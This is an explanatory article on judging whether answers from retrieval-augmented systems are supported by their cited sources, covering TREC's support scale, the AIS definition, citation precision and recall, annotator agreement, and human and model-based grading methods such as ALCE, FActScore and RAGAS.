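# Judging whether an answer is supported by its source documents, and what highlighted passages do for human checkers

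## What it means for a source to support an answer

Retrieval-augmented generation is a way of building question-answering systems in which a search component fetches documents and a language model writes an answer from them. Developers use it because a language model without retrieved documents tends to produce made-up claims and has no information newer than its training data. Many of these systems also attach citations so that readers can trace a statement back to a document. But an answer can look well sourced even when the cited passage contains only half of the statement or is about something else.

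Checking whether an answer is supported means comparing it with its sources. A person can do this by reading, and a second language model can do it much faster. The two can also be combined, with a machine marking passages that seem relevant to each statement, called highlights, and a person starting from those. Researchers disagree about which of these methods to trust, and the disagreement is hard to follow because they have never agreed on terms. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, surveyed 134 papers on text generation with evidence and counted 300 different metrics, but found only two evaluation frameworks that more than one study had used.

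### From a question to a cited answer

Much of the evidence on support comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly exercise run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST gives research teams the same questions and documents and compares the systems they build. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers of the 2024 edition cut about 11 million web documents into 113.5 million overlapping passages. Each passage is ten sentences long and begins five sentences after the one before it, so most sentences occur in two passages.

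The 2025 edition used the same collection. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes the pipeline that the organisers offered to teams without their own search engine. Two search models each retrieve 1,000 candidate passages for a question. A program merges the two lists, language models reorder the result, and the pipeline keeps the top 100 passages. The answering model receives the question and passages from that list. It writes an answer of at most 400 words and cites, for each sentence, the identifiers of the passages that are supposed to support it.

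Suppose somebody asks such a system about the lighthouse at Carrow Head, an invented place. The search returns two passages. Passage 1, from a tourist board, reads: "The Carrow Head lighthouse opened in 1871 and stands 31 metres tall." Passage 2, from a local newspaper, reads: "The Carrow Head lighthouse drew 40,000 visitors in 2022 and 50,000 in 2023." The model then writes this answer:

> The Carrow Head lighthouse opened in 1871 and has granite walls (passage 1). It drew 50,000 visitors in 2023, a quarter more than in 2022 (passage 2). It closes in winter.

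Schreieder and colleagues found that 58% of the approaches that draw on outside evidence search first and then write, as here. Another 18% write first and then look for documents that match the text. The answers look the same, but in the second group the cited passage played no part in the writing. A checker can still judge support by comparing the passage with the answer, because support depends on their content and not on how the model produced the answer.

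The amount of text a citation points to matters more. In the same survey, 43% of the studies cite whole documents, 40% cite paragraphs, and only 12% cite single sentences, so a reader who follows a citation usually still has to find the supporting text.

### Support and truth

A claim is one statement in an answer that a reader can check on its own. The lighthouse answer has three sentences but five claims, because two of the sentences contain two claims each. A source supports a claim if it contains the same information. Other authors use "groundedness", "faithfulness" or "attribution" to mean much the same thing as support. They often call a failure of support a "hallucination", but that word is also used for plain falsehoods, which makes it ambiguous. A human judge is a person who decides whether a source supports a claim, and a model grader is a language model that does the same. Their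 decision, such as "full support", is called a verdict.

A claim is correct if it is true, regardless of what the cited source contains. In their guidelines, Schreieder and colleagues advise evaluators to always measure correctness, and to measure either citation or attribution as well. If annotators have marked the right sources, evaluators measure citation, which is whether the text cites those sources. Otherwise they measure attribution, which is whether some source backs the text.

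General factuality is whether an answer's statements as a whole are right, with no special treatment of numbers. Figures need a separate term, numerical correctness, which is whether each figure has the right value, unit, period and subject, and follows from the source by correct arithmetic. The phrase "a quarter more" does not appear in passage 2, so a judge has to subtract 40,000 from 50,000 and divide the difference by 40,000, which gives 25%. If the model had divided by 50,000 and written "a fifth more", a judge reading only for the general meaning might well have missed the error.

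A claim can be supported by a source but false, or true but unsupported. Suppose the Carrow Head lighthouse opened in 1874, as harbour records show, and the tourist board copied the date wrongly. Suppose also that the walls are granite, the newspaper's visitor figures are right, and the lighthouse stays open all year. The answer then includes all four kinds of claim: supported and true, supported and false, unsupported and true, and unsupported and false.

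| Claim | In the cited passage | In fact | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| It drew 50,000 visitors in 2023 | 50,000 | 50,000 | Supported and true |
| It opened in 1871 | 1871 | 1874 | Supported and false |
| It has granite walls | Nothing about the walls | Granite | Unsupported and true |
| It closes in winter | No citation | Open all year | Unsupported and false |

Someone judging support is right to accept the date and reject the claim about granite. The tourist board got the date wrong, and even a careful reading of passage 1 would not reveal that.

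Evaluators faced these cases long before language models could write. In 2000 the ninth TREC (TREC-9) asked systems to answer factual questions with short snippets of text, each with the identifier of a supporting document. The previous year, judges had marked responses only as right or wrong. TREC-9 added the label "unsupported", which NIST's *Question Answering Collections* defines as a snippet that contains the right answer but comes with a document from which a reader cannot tell that it is right. For example, a system might find the answer elsewhere and name a loosely related document. Strict scoring counted such a response as wrong, and lenient scoring counted it as correct. Judges accepted an answer that its document supported even if the document was wrong, according to NIST's conference slide *TREC-9 Track Evaluation*.

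### The "according to" test

The TREC-9 rules left much to the judge's sense of what a document allows one to recognise. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2023) replaced that with a formal definition, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). AIS applies to a sentence and its context, which consists of the preceding sentences and the time of reading. The system must have supplied a source, and the sentence must be interpretable before anyone checks it against that source.

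Interpretability comes first because people and machines rarely talk in complete statements. In the running example of Rashkin and colleagues, a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album, learns that it was "Wonderwall Music", and asks how old he was when it came out. The system replies "25 years old". No document can support or fail to support those three words alone, but in context they mean that George Harrison was 25 years old when "Wonderwall Music" came out, and a document can support that. Linguists call this fuller sentence an explicature. It keeps the meaning of the original but can be understood by someone who hasn't seen the conversation. The judge tests the explicature instead of the original reply.

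Some replies have no explicature. If the system had answered "the band was The Beatles", nobody could tell which band it meant or why, so the answer would fail without any check of the source. The explicature must also be a statement that stands on its own. "George Harrison was 25 years old" fails this test because it lacks a time, while "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" passes once the reader knows today's date. Questions such as "Have you heard that album?" fall outside the definition, and Rashkin and colleagues leave them to future work.

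A source supports an answer if an ordinary hearer would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to the source, X" is true, where X is the answer's explicature (what it says in context). This definition allows arithmetic and reasoning in several steps. For example, a Wikipedia paragraph that gives Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968 supports the claim that he was 25 when the album came out, even though it never states his age.

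The test does not specify how much background knowledge a reader may use. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a source that lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a sentence that says the whole "Lord of the Rings" trilogy runs 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader must also know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that the sentence refers to the theatrical editions, the ones the source lists. Someone who knows the films will probably judge the sentence attributable at once, while a strict reader who doesn't know them may not, and neither has misread anything. Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that the "ordinary hearer" is an idealisation. Real judges differ in what they know and in how strictly they apply the test, so some disagreement among careful people is inherent in the concept.

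AIS rates a whole sentence "not fully attributable" if any part of it is missing from the source, if its wording is misleading, or if it leaves out context that changes the meaning. The first sentence of the lighthouse answer therefore fails, because the source doesn't support the detail about granite. The shorter sentence "The Carrow Head lighthouse opened in 1871" would pass, even though the date is wrong. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately treat the source as the reference and leave its quality to be judged by some other measure.

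### Full, partial and no support

The TREC organisers use three levels of support rather than a yes-or-no test, which would treat a sentence with one unsupported adjective the same as a sentence with no basis. Under the scale that Thakur and colleagues give, a sentence has full support if the cited passage backs all of its information, partial support if the passage backs only some of it, and no support if the passage is "completely irrelevant" and backs none of it. A sentence without a citation automatically counts as having no support.

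Upadhyay and colleagues, who kept the scale for 2025, illustrate it with a passage about American sport that touches on college scholarships, racial integration and the influence of business. Three sentences cite the passage. The one about COVID-19 disrupting training and sponsorship received no support. The one about Jackie Robinson's breaking of racial barriers still resonating while inequality remains a critical concern received partial support, because the passage mentions Robinson's entry into baseball but not everything the sentence adds. The one about sport having a "multi-faceted" impact on pay, inclusion, culture and business received full support, though it is the least specific of the three. Vague sentences are easy to support, so a system could get better verdicts by writing vaguely.

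The scale also has no separate label for contradiction. Suppose the model had cited a passage that gives the opening date as 1874 for its claim of 1871. The passage is relevant, but the claim would have to be labeled "no support", just as it would if the passage were about another lighthouse. In the instructions for their model grader (GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024), Thakur and colleagues drop the word "irrelevant" and ask only whether the citation supports any part of the statement. This removes the awkward wording, but contradiction and absence of support still share a label, and a reader who relies on the answer would surely want to tell them apart.

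To turn verdicts into a score for a whole answer, evaluators compute two numbers. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their sentences. Citation recall is the share of sentences that their citations support. The weighted versions give full support a weight of 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0:

- weighted precision = sum of the weights ÷ number of citations
- weighted recall = sum of the weights ÷ number of sentences

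The lighthouse answer follows the same pattern as the worked example in Thakur and colleagues. Its first sentence has a partly supporting citation (0.5), its second has a fully supporting one (1), and its third has none. Precision is the sum of these weights divided by the number of citations, 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75. Recall is the same sum divided by the number of sentences, 1.5 ÷ 3 = 0.5, so the uncited sentence lowers recall but not precision.

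Precision is meant to penalise citing too much and recall to penalise citing too little, and neither is much use alone. If only one sentence in a ten-sentence answer has a citation, and the cited source fully supports it, precision is 1 but recall is 0.1. Recall also drops when a system leaves its opening or summary sentences uncited, even where a human writer would see no need for a reference.

In practice, TREC checks fewer citations than the formulas cover. Teams in 2024 could cite up to 20 passages for a sentence, but the judges read only the first because reading them all would have been too expensive. Upadhyay and colleagues report the same cost-saving limit for 2025. Precision and recall are therefore identical if every sentence has at least one citation, and adding 19 useless citations after a good one does not lower a system's score.

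The first lighthouse sentence scored 0.5 because the source supports its date, even though the date is false. The granite walls are real, but they added nothing to the score because the source doesn't support them. A measure of support should work this way, so a precision of 0.75 doesn't mean that an answer is three-quarters right.

### Agreement between judges

All of these scores rest on somebody's verdicts, and verdicts differ. One answer in the 2024 evaluation concerned Taylor Swift's relationships, and one of its sentences held that she had become less naive and more discerning as she matured. The cited passage quoted an acquaintance who found her "way less naive" now. The human judge's verdict was no support; GPT-4o's was partial support. On the wording of the scale the partial verdict looks better, since the passage does contain part of the sentence, but a single case settles little.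 To find out how far two judges can stand in for each other one needs both their verdicts on many claims, and a way of summarising the comparison. (TREC-9 offered no such check: a single assessor judged each question, as another slide, NIST's *QA Judgments*, notes.)

The plain percentage of matching verdicts flatters the judges, because two people who labelled claims by tossing coins would also match some of the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts that share. It is the agreement observed beyond chance, divided by the most that anyone could have achieved beyond chance:

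kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two judges label claims "supported" or "unsupported", and each uses each label half the time. By chance, they would both choose "supported" on a quarter of the claims and "unsupported" on another quarter, so chance agreement is 50%. If they actually agree on 70%, kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance level, and negative for agreement below it.

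Kappa's chance term depends on how lopsided the labels are. If both judges find 90% of claims supported, chance alone gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% agreement. Two such judges who agree on 86% of the claims therefore have a kappa of only about 0.22. They agree mostly because nearly everything gets the same label, and they often disagree on the few claims that might be unsupported, which are the ones a checker needs to catch. In its basic form, kappa also counts a disagreement between full and partial support as heavily as one between full and none, so on a three-level scale it can make small disagreements look worse than they are. How high kappa needs to be depends on what the judgments will be used for.

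Kendall's tau instead measures how closely two methods agree on the order of the same systems. Each possible pair of systems counts as an agreement if both methods rank it the same way and a disagreement if they rank it in opposite ways. If there are no ties, tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs. For example, if human judges rank four systems A, B, C, D from best to worst and a model grader ranks them A, C, B, D, the two methods agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one (B against C), so tau is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or about 0.67. Tau ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

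A grader can do well on tau, which compares rankings of systems, and badly on kappa, which compares individual verdicts. A system's score is an average over many sentences, so if the grader's mistakes fall evenly on all the systems, the ranking stays mostly the same, even when there are many mistakes. Upadhyay and colleagues saw something similar in a related task, judging whether retrieved passages are relevant to a question. Automatic and human assessments ranked whole systems very similarly but matched less closely on individual questions. The ranking may be enough for a developer choosing between two systems, but a reader checking one doubtful sentence in an answer needs the individual verdict to be right.

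## The case for human readers as the standard of judgment

A verdict on a single sentence can only be right or wrong relative to some standard. On one view, that standard is a careful human reader, because of how support is defined. Rashkin and colleagues tie support to what an ordinary hearer would affirm, so whether a passage supports a claim depends on how competent readers understand the two texts. Support differs in this way from temperature, which a thermometer can measure more accurately than a hand because it is there whether or not anyone feels it. If every competent reader agreed that passage 1 gives the lighthouse's opening date, it would make no sense to add that the passage might still fail to support the date.

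People who build automatic methods mostly treat human judgment as the standard. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, trained a question-answering system called GopherCite at DeepMind. They steered it with a second model that learned to predict which of two answers a human rater would prefer, and whether the rater would find an answer plausible and supported. A model that is trained on human verdicts and scored by how well it matches them cannot score higher than the verdicts themselves.

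Those who hold this view think the final judgment belongs to a human reader, even if some machine verdicts are better than some human ones. They can grant that the definition appeals to an ideal reader, and that a machine might come closer to that ideal than a tired annotator does. But to show that the machine was right about a particular claim, someone has to reread the passage more carefully than the annotator did, which is still human reading. Much then depends on how to get people to read carefully.

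### Two questions in a fixed order

Rashkin and colleagues describe in detail how they trained nine full-time annotators in Hyderabad and checked their work. The annotators were native speakers of Indian English with no background in linguistics. Training began with a pilot of 50 to 100 items for each kind of text, in which annotators had to justify every rating in writing. The researchers read the justifications for common errors, gave the annotators feedback and revised the instructions. They then checked some of the later ratings for errors that had persisted. Meanwhile, the annotators collected cases they found hard to decide, and the researchers ruled on these and added the recurring patterns to the guidelines. A lead on the annotators' own team also audited samples of the finished work.

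For each item, an annotator first sees the answer and any preceding conversation, but not the source, and decides whether all of the answer is interpretable. An answer with an unclear pronoun or a garbled phrase is not evaluated further. The source is hidden at this point because readers habitually use whatever is in front of them to make sense of a vague sentence. Suppose Carrow Head also has a railway station, and a system answers a question about the village with "It closed in 1990." Someone who has just read a passage about the station will take "it" to mean the station, while someone who hasn't will notice that the sentence could be about either building.

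If the answer passes, the annotator sees the source and decides whether it fully supports everything in the answer. Besides the "according to" test, the guidelines offer a test borrowed from journalism, in which annotators imagine they wrote the source and decide whether they would accept the answer as an accurate representation of it. Annotators can also flag an item that nobody could fairly judge, for instance because the source text is corrupt or requires expert knowledge. Five people judge each item, and the majority decides.

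As one would expect, annotators judged more answers attributable when the model could see the source document while writing. Rashkin and colleagues compared models with and without the document, all trained on the same data, on QReCC, a collection of conversational questions. Annotators judged 87% to 88% of the interpretable answers attributable when the model had the document, and 22% to 25% when it didn't.

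The human-written reference texts did surprisingly badly, with annotators finding only 54% of the interpretable reference summaries of news articles attributable, and only 16% of the reference replies in a set of conversations about Wikipedia topics. One football summary says that Blackpool were bottom of their league, which the article never mentions, probably because the journalist assumed readers knew. People who write from a source routinely add to it unless told not to, so the case for human judgment is a case for people as trained readers and gives what they write no special standing.

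### How far the annotators agreed

Rashkin and colleagues report how often pairs of annotators gave the same rating. They also report Krippendorff's alpha, which is on the same scale as kappa but can handle more than two annotators.

| Text (dataset) | Interpretable: pairs that agree | Interpretable: alpha | Supported: pairs that agree | Supported: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational answers (QReCC) | 96% | 0.91 | 89% | 0.76 |
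| Conversational answers (Wizard of Wikipedia) | 93% | 0.60 | 88% | 0.79 |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 80% | 0.46 | 89% | 0.69 |
| Sentences describing tables (ToTTo) | 95% | 0.84 | 92% | 0.74 |

Alpha for the support question is between 0.69 and 0.79 on all four datasets, even though checking a chat reply is very different from checking a news summary. Alpha for interpretability varied much more. In the Wizard of Wikipedia row, pairs of raters agreed on interpretability 93% of the time, but alpha is only 0.60 because nearly all the answers were interpretable, and such lopsided labels lower alpha for a given rate of agreement.

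Five people with the same training may agree because they share a habit. To check this, two of the paper's authors judged 50 items from each of two datasets and discussed their differences until they reached a consensus. Individual annotators matched that consensus on support 86% of the time for news summaries (alpha 0.61) and 78% of the time for QReCC (alpha 0.54), somewhat less than they matched each other. Their agreement with the consensus on whether the news summaries were interpretable was no better than chance (alpha −0.04). The authors found many of the summaries too vague to interpret, but the annotators had marked them interpretable.

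Most of the QReCC disagreements over support were about names. One answer said the musician John Mayer had founded a charity, but the cited document called him only "mayer". The annotators accepted this, but the authors did not. Fifty items is a small sample, and the two experts had helped write the rules, so their stricter reading isn't automatically right. Still, a majority vote among the annotators would not have revealed the disagreement.

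### What judges mark besides a verdict

A yes-or-no verdict doesn't show what the judge looked at, and several projects have asked people for more detail. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that searches the web, collects extracts as references and writes an answer from them. Contractors compared two answers to the same question. For each answer, they read the text with its references, rated how trustworthy the references were, and then marked how well supported each claim was and how relevant it was to the question. They then compared the two answers on several criteria and finally on overall usefulness.

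In Nakano and colleagues' study, the marks are on the answer rather than the source. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. This standard is more lenient than AIS about uncited facts and stricter about the quality of sources. Nakano and colleagues thought that independently researching whether claims were true would be difficult and subjective, so they did not require contractors to do it. Checking a claim against given references is easier, and so is writing an unambiguous procedure for it.

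The claim marks had little direct effect on WebGPT. For most of the project, contractors had to complete every step on only a tenth of the tasks and could give only the final rating on the rest. Only that rating was used in training, and the researchers saw no significant improvement when they tried using some of the other annotations. The marks may have been useful mainly because they made contractors go through an answer claim by claim before picking a favourite.

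GopherCite divides the work differently. The system attaches a word-for-word quotation to its answer, and people judge the pair. Menick and colleagues asked raters whether the answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply in conversation, and whether the quotation supported it. One question was which West Yorkshire town on the River Aire has a rugby league team. The system answered "Castleford" and quoted a sentence about the town's team. The answer was rated plausible but not supported, and the quotation mentions neither the county nor the river.

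GopherCite's instructions to raters define support as evidence "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true". A rater who knows that an answer is false must therefore mark it unsupported, though the same answer could pass under AIS. As a result, GopherCite's label mixes support with correctness to a degree that depends on what each rater knows. Raters also saw only the quotation and the title of its page, so they couldn't tell whether the next sentence contradicted it.

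Three raters judged each answer. They found answers from the best versions of GopherCite both plausible and supported for 80% of 115 factual questions that people had typed into Google, and for 67% of 121 questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Menick and colleagues also took correct short answers that people had written for the Google questions and paired each with the Wikipedia passage containing the answer. These scored 83.5%, but the same answers scored only 3.5% when paired with a random sentence from the same article. Raters who were just approving answers that sounded right would have given both sets similar scores, so the gap is fairly good evidence that they were reading the quotations.

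People can also mark passages before an answer exists. In *GaRAGe*, Sorodoc, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had professional annotators label 35,351 passages that a search system had retrieved for 2,366 questions, about 15 per question. The annotators marked whether each passage answered the question, gave related information, was outdated, had an unknown date or was irrelevant. About 31% of the passages answered the question and 27% were irrelevant. The annotators then used the relevant passages to write a long answer with citations to each question. For 427 questions, the passages were not good enough, so they wrote a refusal instead.

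These relevance labels record whether a passage bears on a question, not whether it supports a particular claim. The citations in the written answers come closer to recording support. In a separate exercise, annotators checked 300 of the answers and found at least one supporting passage for 97% of the 2,340 claims.

### Why a judge should mark the passage

If a judge decides that a six-page document fully supports an answer, a colleague who wants to check that decision has to read all six pages. When the judge has also marked the sentence that decided it, the colleague can read that sentence first and will often need nothing else, which makes auditing quick enough to do regularly.

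Marked passages also help when judges disagree. Suppose an answer claims that "The Carrow Head lighthouse has had no keeper since 1988" and cites a six-page history by the harbour trust. One judge, Ines, finds no support for the claim, and another, Tom, finds full support. An adjudicator who sees only the verdicts can't tell why they differ. But Ines has marked the closest she could find to support, a sentence on page 2: "In 1985 the trust still employed two keepers." Tom has marked a sentence on page 5: "The last keeper left in March 1988, and nobody has replaced him." Ines had skimmed page 5 and missed that sentence, so the two judges had not disagreed about what any sentence meant. She reads it and changes her verdict.

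If page 5 had read only "The trust automated the lamp in March 1988" and both judges had marked that sentence, they could still have disagreed. Tom might think that an automatic lamp needs no keeper, while Ines might point out that somebody may have stayed on to look after the building. More searching wouldn't help, since they would be looking at the same words. They would differ over how much a reader may infer, which the phrase "ordinary hearer" leaves open. The adjudicator could make a rule for such cases, or keep both verdicts as a sign that the claim is ambiguous. An error rate that combined this disagreement with Ines's skimming would be hard to interpret, because more attention could fix only the skimming.

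Highlighted passages are less useful when a judge decides that an answer is unsupported. A judge who finds no support has nothing to highlight (Ines's near miss helps the adjudicator but doesn't prove her verdict), and nobody can confirm that support is missing without reading the document again. Rashkin and colleagues' annotators noticed the same difference. They could just pick out the relevant parts of the source when text was well supported, but had to go through the whole source when information was unsupported. The best evidence for a verdict of no support is probably that several people have each looked and found nothing.

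Finally, other people can use the marks later as reference data. Sorodoc and colleagues measured the share of answers from 11 language models that dealt adequately with the question and had support somewhere in the retrieved passages. They then measured it again, accepting support only from passages that people had labelled relevant. Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 70.5% to 59.4%, and GPT-4o from 59.3% to 52.9%. An answer that faithfully repeats an outdated passage can pass the first test, and the human labels are needed to catch it. People supplied these labels, but GPT-4o did the scoring. Only an experiment can show whether marking a passage also improves the judge's own verdict.

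### The 2023 audit of generative search engines

The best-known human audit of cited answers dates from early 2023, when search engines that write their answers were new. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, put 1,450 queries to each of Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. The queries included old Google searches, debate topics and essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. Some were Reddit questions that the researchers submitted as soon as they were posted, so that no engine could copy answers from the thread.

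Liu and colleagues recruited 34 annotators through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Candidates had to read the guidelines, judge five sample answers and review personal feedback on their work. Annotators first rated how fluent and how useful each answer seemed. They then used the AIS test to decide whether each sentence's citations fully supported it. Finally, they judged whether each citation gave full, partial or no support. If the support was full or partial, they pasted in the smallest set of sentences from the web page that justified their judgment.

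The scoring is stricter than the weighted version at TREC. A sentence counts towards recall only if its citations fully support it. A citation that supports part of a sentence counts towards precision only if the sentence's citations together support the whole sentence and no single one does. For example, a sentence might link cycling to a healthier heart and lower cholesterol, with one cited page supporting the first link and another the second.

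| Engine (February–March 2023) | Citation recall | Citation precision | Usefulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentences. YouChat lowers the first average considerably. The other three engines average 65%, which still leaves about a third of sentences without full support. The engines' results aren't strictly comparable, because NeevaAI declined to answer nearly 23% of the queries while the others answered almost all of them. The figures also can't be used to judge current products.

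The engine with the least precise citations was rated most useful, and the one with the most precise citations was rated least useful. The correlation between precision and usefulness was −0.96, though four engines are weak evidence for a general rule. The pasted sentences let Liu and colleagues look for an explanation by measuring how closely each statement resembled its evidence. Engines that stuck closer to the wording of their sources also had higher precision. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution, which were well supported but didn't answer the question.

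The audit slightly complicates the case for human readers. Annotators rated the answers an average of 4.5 out of 5 for usefulness, but after opening the cited pages, they found that about half of the sentences lacked full support. A person's impression of an answer appears to be a poor test of support, so the case for human readers depends on the judgment of people who have read the source.

### Cost and inattention

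Critics object that such reading is slow, and so dull that people start to skim. It does take time and money. Experienced annotators in the AIS study took an average of 73 seconds for a conversational answer and 264 seconds for a news summary. With five judges per item, that comes to about 6 and 22 minutes of paid work. A WebGPT comparison took around 10 minutes. Annotators in the search-engine audit took about four minutes for an answer with citations and earned $1.00 for it, while GaRAGe's annotation firm quoted $9.65 per question.

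An audit doesn't require people to read every answer from a popular search engine, which would be too expensive at these prices. In the 2023 study, one verdict on each of the answers, of which there were at most 5,800, cost no more than $5,800 in annotators' pay. Rashkin and colleagues suggest scoring the easier outputs automatically and having people judge the difficult ones.

Training is the usual remedy for inattention. In the AIS study, the auditor approved 67% of the sampled ratings in the first batch of news summaries, 87% in the second, 94% in the third and all of them after that. The improvement is plausible but roughly measured, because the first figure rests on only five or six ratings and the auditor belonged to the annotators' own team. When Rashkin and colleagues later gave the same task to untrained annotators, the majority verdict matched the experts' verdict on 27 of 50 summaries.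 That count seems to include the interpretability question, on which even the trained annotators disagreed with the experts, so lack of training may explain only some of the shortfall.

Researchers can also choose which raters to keep and how to pay them. Menick and colleagues kept raters whose preferences agreed with their own on at least 85% of a test set, which screens out careless raters but also careful ones who disagree with the researchers. Nakano and colleagues gave contractors a paid trial and paid them by the hour, so that nobody gained by rushing. They also surveyed contractors about the shortcuts they had been taking. Contractors in their study, WebGPT, still agreed with each other only 73% of the time and with the researchers 74% of the time, but they were judging which answer was better overall, a looser question than whether a source supports a claim.

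Having several judges per item reduces the slips that remain after training. If each judge independently gets 10% of claims wrong, the majority is wrong on about 3% with three judges and fewer than 1% with five. These figures depend heavily on the errors being independent. Lapses of concentration may be close to independent, but a supporting sentence buried on page 5 is easy for everyone to miss, and the whole team in Hyderabad could accept a bare surname. Adding judges does little to reduce these shared errors. Someone has to notice the pattern, rule on it and change the guidelines, as Rashkin and colleagues did when they set out how fully a source must name a person. Some mistakes still get through, and human judges at TREC made enough of them for researchers to measure.

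None of these remedies shortens the reading, and using five judges multiplies it by five. Rashkin and colleagues tried several task designs, including one with a five-point scale and one that went sentence by sentence. Whatever the design, annotators reported that reading the source took the longest, and often that it was the hardest part. The researchers suggested finding better ways to display the source, such as having a program highlight the important terms.

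## The case for language models as graders

Annotators in the AIS study spent most of their time reading the source, but a language model can read a long document in seconds. The TREC judges could read only the first of up to 20 citations per sentence. A model can read all 20 in full, and it gets the same written instructions for every answer.

Some evaluations would hardly be possible without language models as graders. FACTS Grounding, which tests whether models keep to a document they have been given, has 1,719 prompts. If 15 models answer all of them, there are 25,785 responses to check. At the pace Rashkin and colleagues recorded for news summaries, five trained annotators would spend a combined 22 minutes on each response. The whole job would take more than 9,400 hours of work, or nearly five years for one person working full time, and most of the models would be obsolete before the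 results came out.

Supporters of model graders can accept that a careful human reader sets the standard. They can have people label a few hundred answers, choose the grader whose verdicts best match those labels, and use it to grade the rest. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) chose their graders' instructions this way in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*. How closely a grader must match the labels, and how closely it does, have to be measured. "Asking a model" can mean several different procedures, and they don't all fail in the same cases.

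### Entailment classifiers

The first automatic graders were entailment classifiers, models trained only to score how likely it is that one text (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). When the premise is a passage and the hypothesis is a claim, this task comes close to the "according to" test.

In *Attributed Question Answering* (2022), Bohnet, Tran and colleagues used such a classifier to score question-answering systems, and called the method AutoAIS. The premise is the cited passage, and the hypothesis combines the question and answer so that a reply such as "25 years old" keeps its context.

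When a sentence has several citations, comparing a single pair of texts is not enough. ALCE, a benchmark from Gao, Yen and colleagues' 2023 paper *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, handles this by removing one citation at a time. Suppose a system writes "The Carrow Head lighthouse opened in 1871 and drew 50,000 visitors in 2023" and cites the tourist board, the newspaper and a passage about the village school. The program first joins all three passages and uses the classifier to check whether they entail the sentence. They do, so the sentence counts towards recall.

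The program then tests whether each cited passage entails the sentence alone, and whether the other passages still entail it without that one. The tourist board's passage doesn't cover the visitors, but it is the only support for the opening date, so the citation is needed. The newspaper's passage also doesn't entail the whole sentence but is needed. The passage about the school supports no part of the sentence, and the other two entail the sentence without it, so the program marks that citation as irrelevant. Two of the three citations are needed, so precision is 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67.

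ALCE's rule closes a loophole that TREC had left open because of cost. At TREC, adding 19 useless citations after one good one did not lower the score. Under ALCE's rule, the same sentence would have a precision of 1 ÷ 20, or 0.05. Working that out could take 41 readings (one of all the passages together, then two for each citation), which no one would ask of a paid annotator.

But the classifier answers only yes or no, so it can't report partial support. Jacovi and colleagues add that specialised classifiers either accept only short texts or can't do the reasoning that some checks require. Large evaluations have since moved to general-purpose language models with written instructions. Thakur and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4o. Commercial services still use the basic arrangement. With the service described in Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*, a developer submits a candidate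 answer, a list of facts to check it against, and a threshold for citations.

### Splitting an answer into claims

A verdict on a whole sentence doesn't show which part is unsupported. In *FActScore* (2023), Min, Krishna and colleagues judged biographies written by language models one fact at a time. One model breaks each sentence into short statements that contain a single fact. A search component fetches Wikipedia passages about the person, and a model decides whether the passages support each statement. The score is the share of supported statements. Since the evaluator supplies the passages, a biography can score well without citing anything.

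RAGAS, which Es, James and colleagues published in the same year, applies the idea to retrieval-augmented generation. Given a question, an answer and the retrieved passages, a model turns the answer into statements and checks whether each can be inferred from the passages. The answer's faithfulness is the share of statements that pass.

RAGAS originally relied on a commercial model. In *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Ispas, Simon and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the procedure with smaller open models, partly because an organisation may not want to send sensitive documents to an outside company. In their version, one model call splits the text into statements and a second labels each statement. An ordinary program then reads the labels and does the arithmetic, because they preferred not to leave that to the model.

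Their example raises a problem they don't discuss. The answer "Albert Einstein was born in Barcelona Spain, 1879" is split into three statements: he was born in Spain, in Barcelona, and in 1879. Against a passage that gives Germany and 1879, the answer scores one out of three. If the splitter kept "Barcelona, Spain" together, there would be two statements and the score would be one out of two. The answer has one mistake, the place of birth, but how much it lowers the score depends on how the splitter divides the answer, so scores from different splitters are hard to compare.

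Splitting an answer into separate statements can also lose meaning. Suppose an answer states that the harbour trust automated the Carrow Head lamp in 1988 because the last keeper had retired. The split might produce "The trust automated the lamp in 1988" and "The last keeper had retired". If the trust's history reports both events but says the trust automated the lamp to save money, both statements pass and the false causal claim is never checked. Qualifiers such as "allegedly" and "until recently" can get lost in the same way.

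Pronouns are easier to repair. A splitter can rewrite "It closed in 1990" as "The Carrow Head railway station closed in 1990", which spells out what the sentence means in context (its explicature). But if "it" meant the lighthouse, the grader will check a claim the answer never made. It is safer to show the grader the full answer next to each statement, or to label the sentences within the answer.

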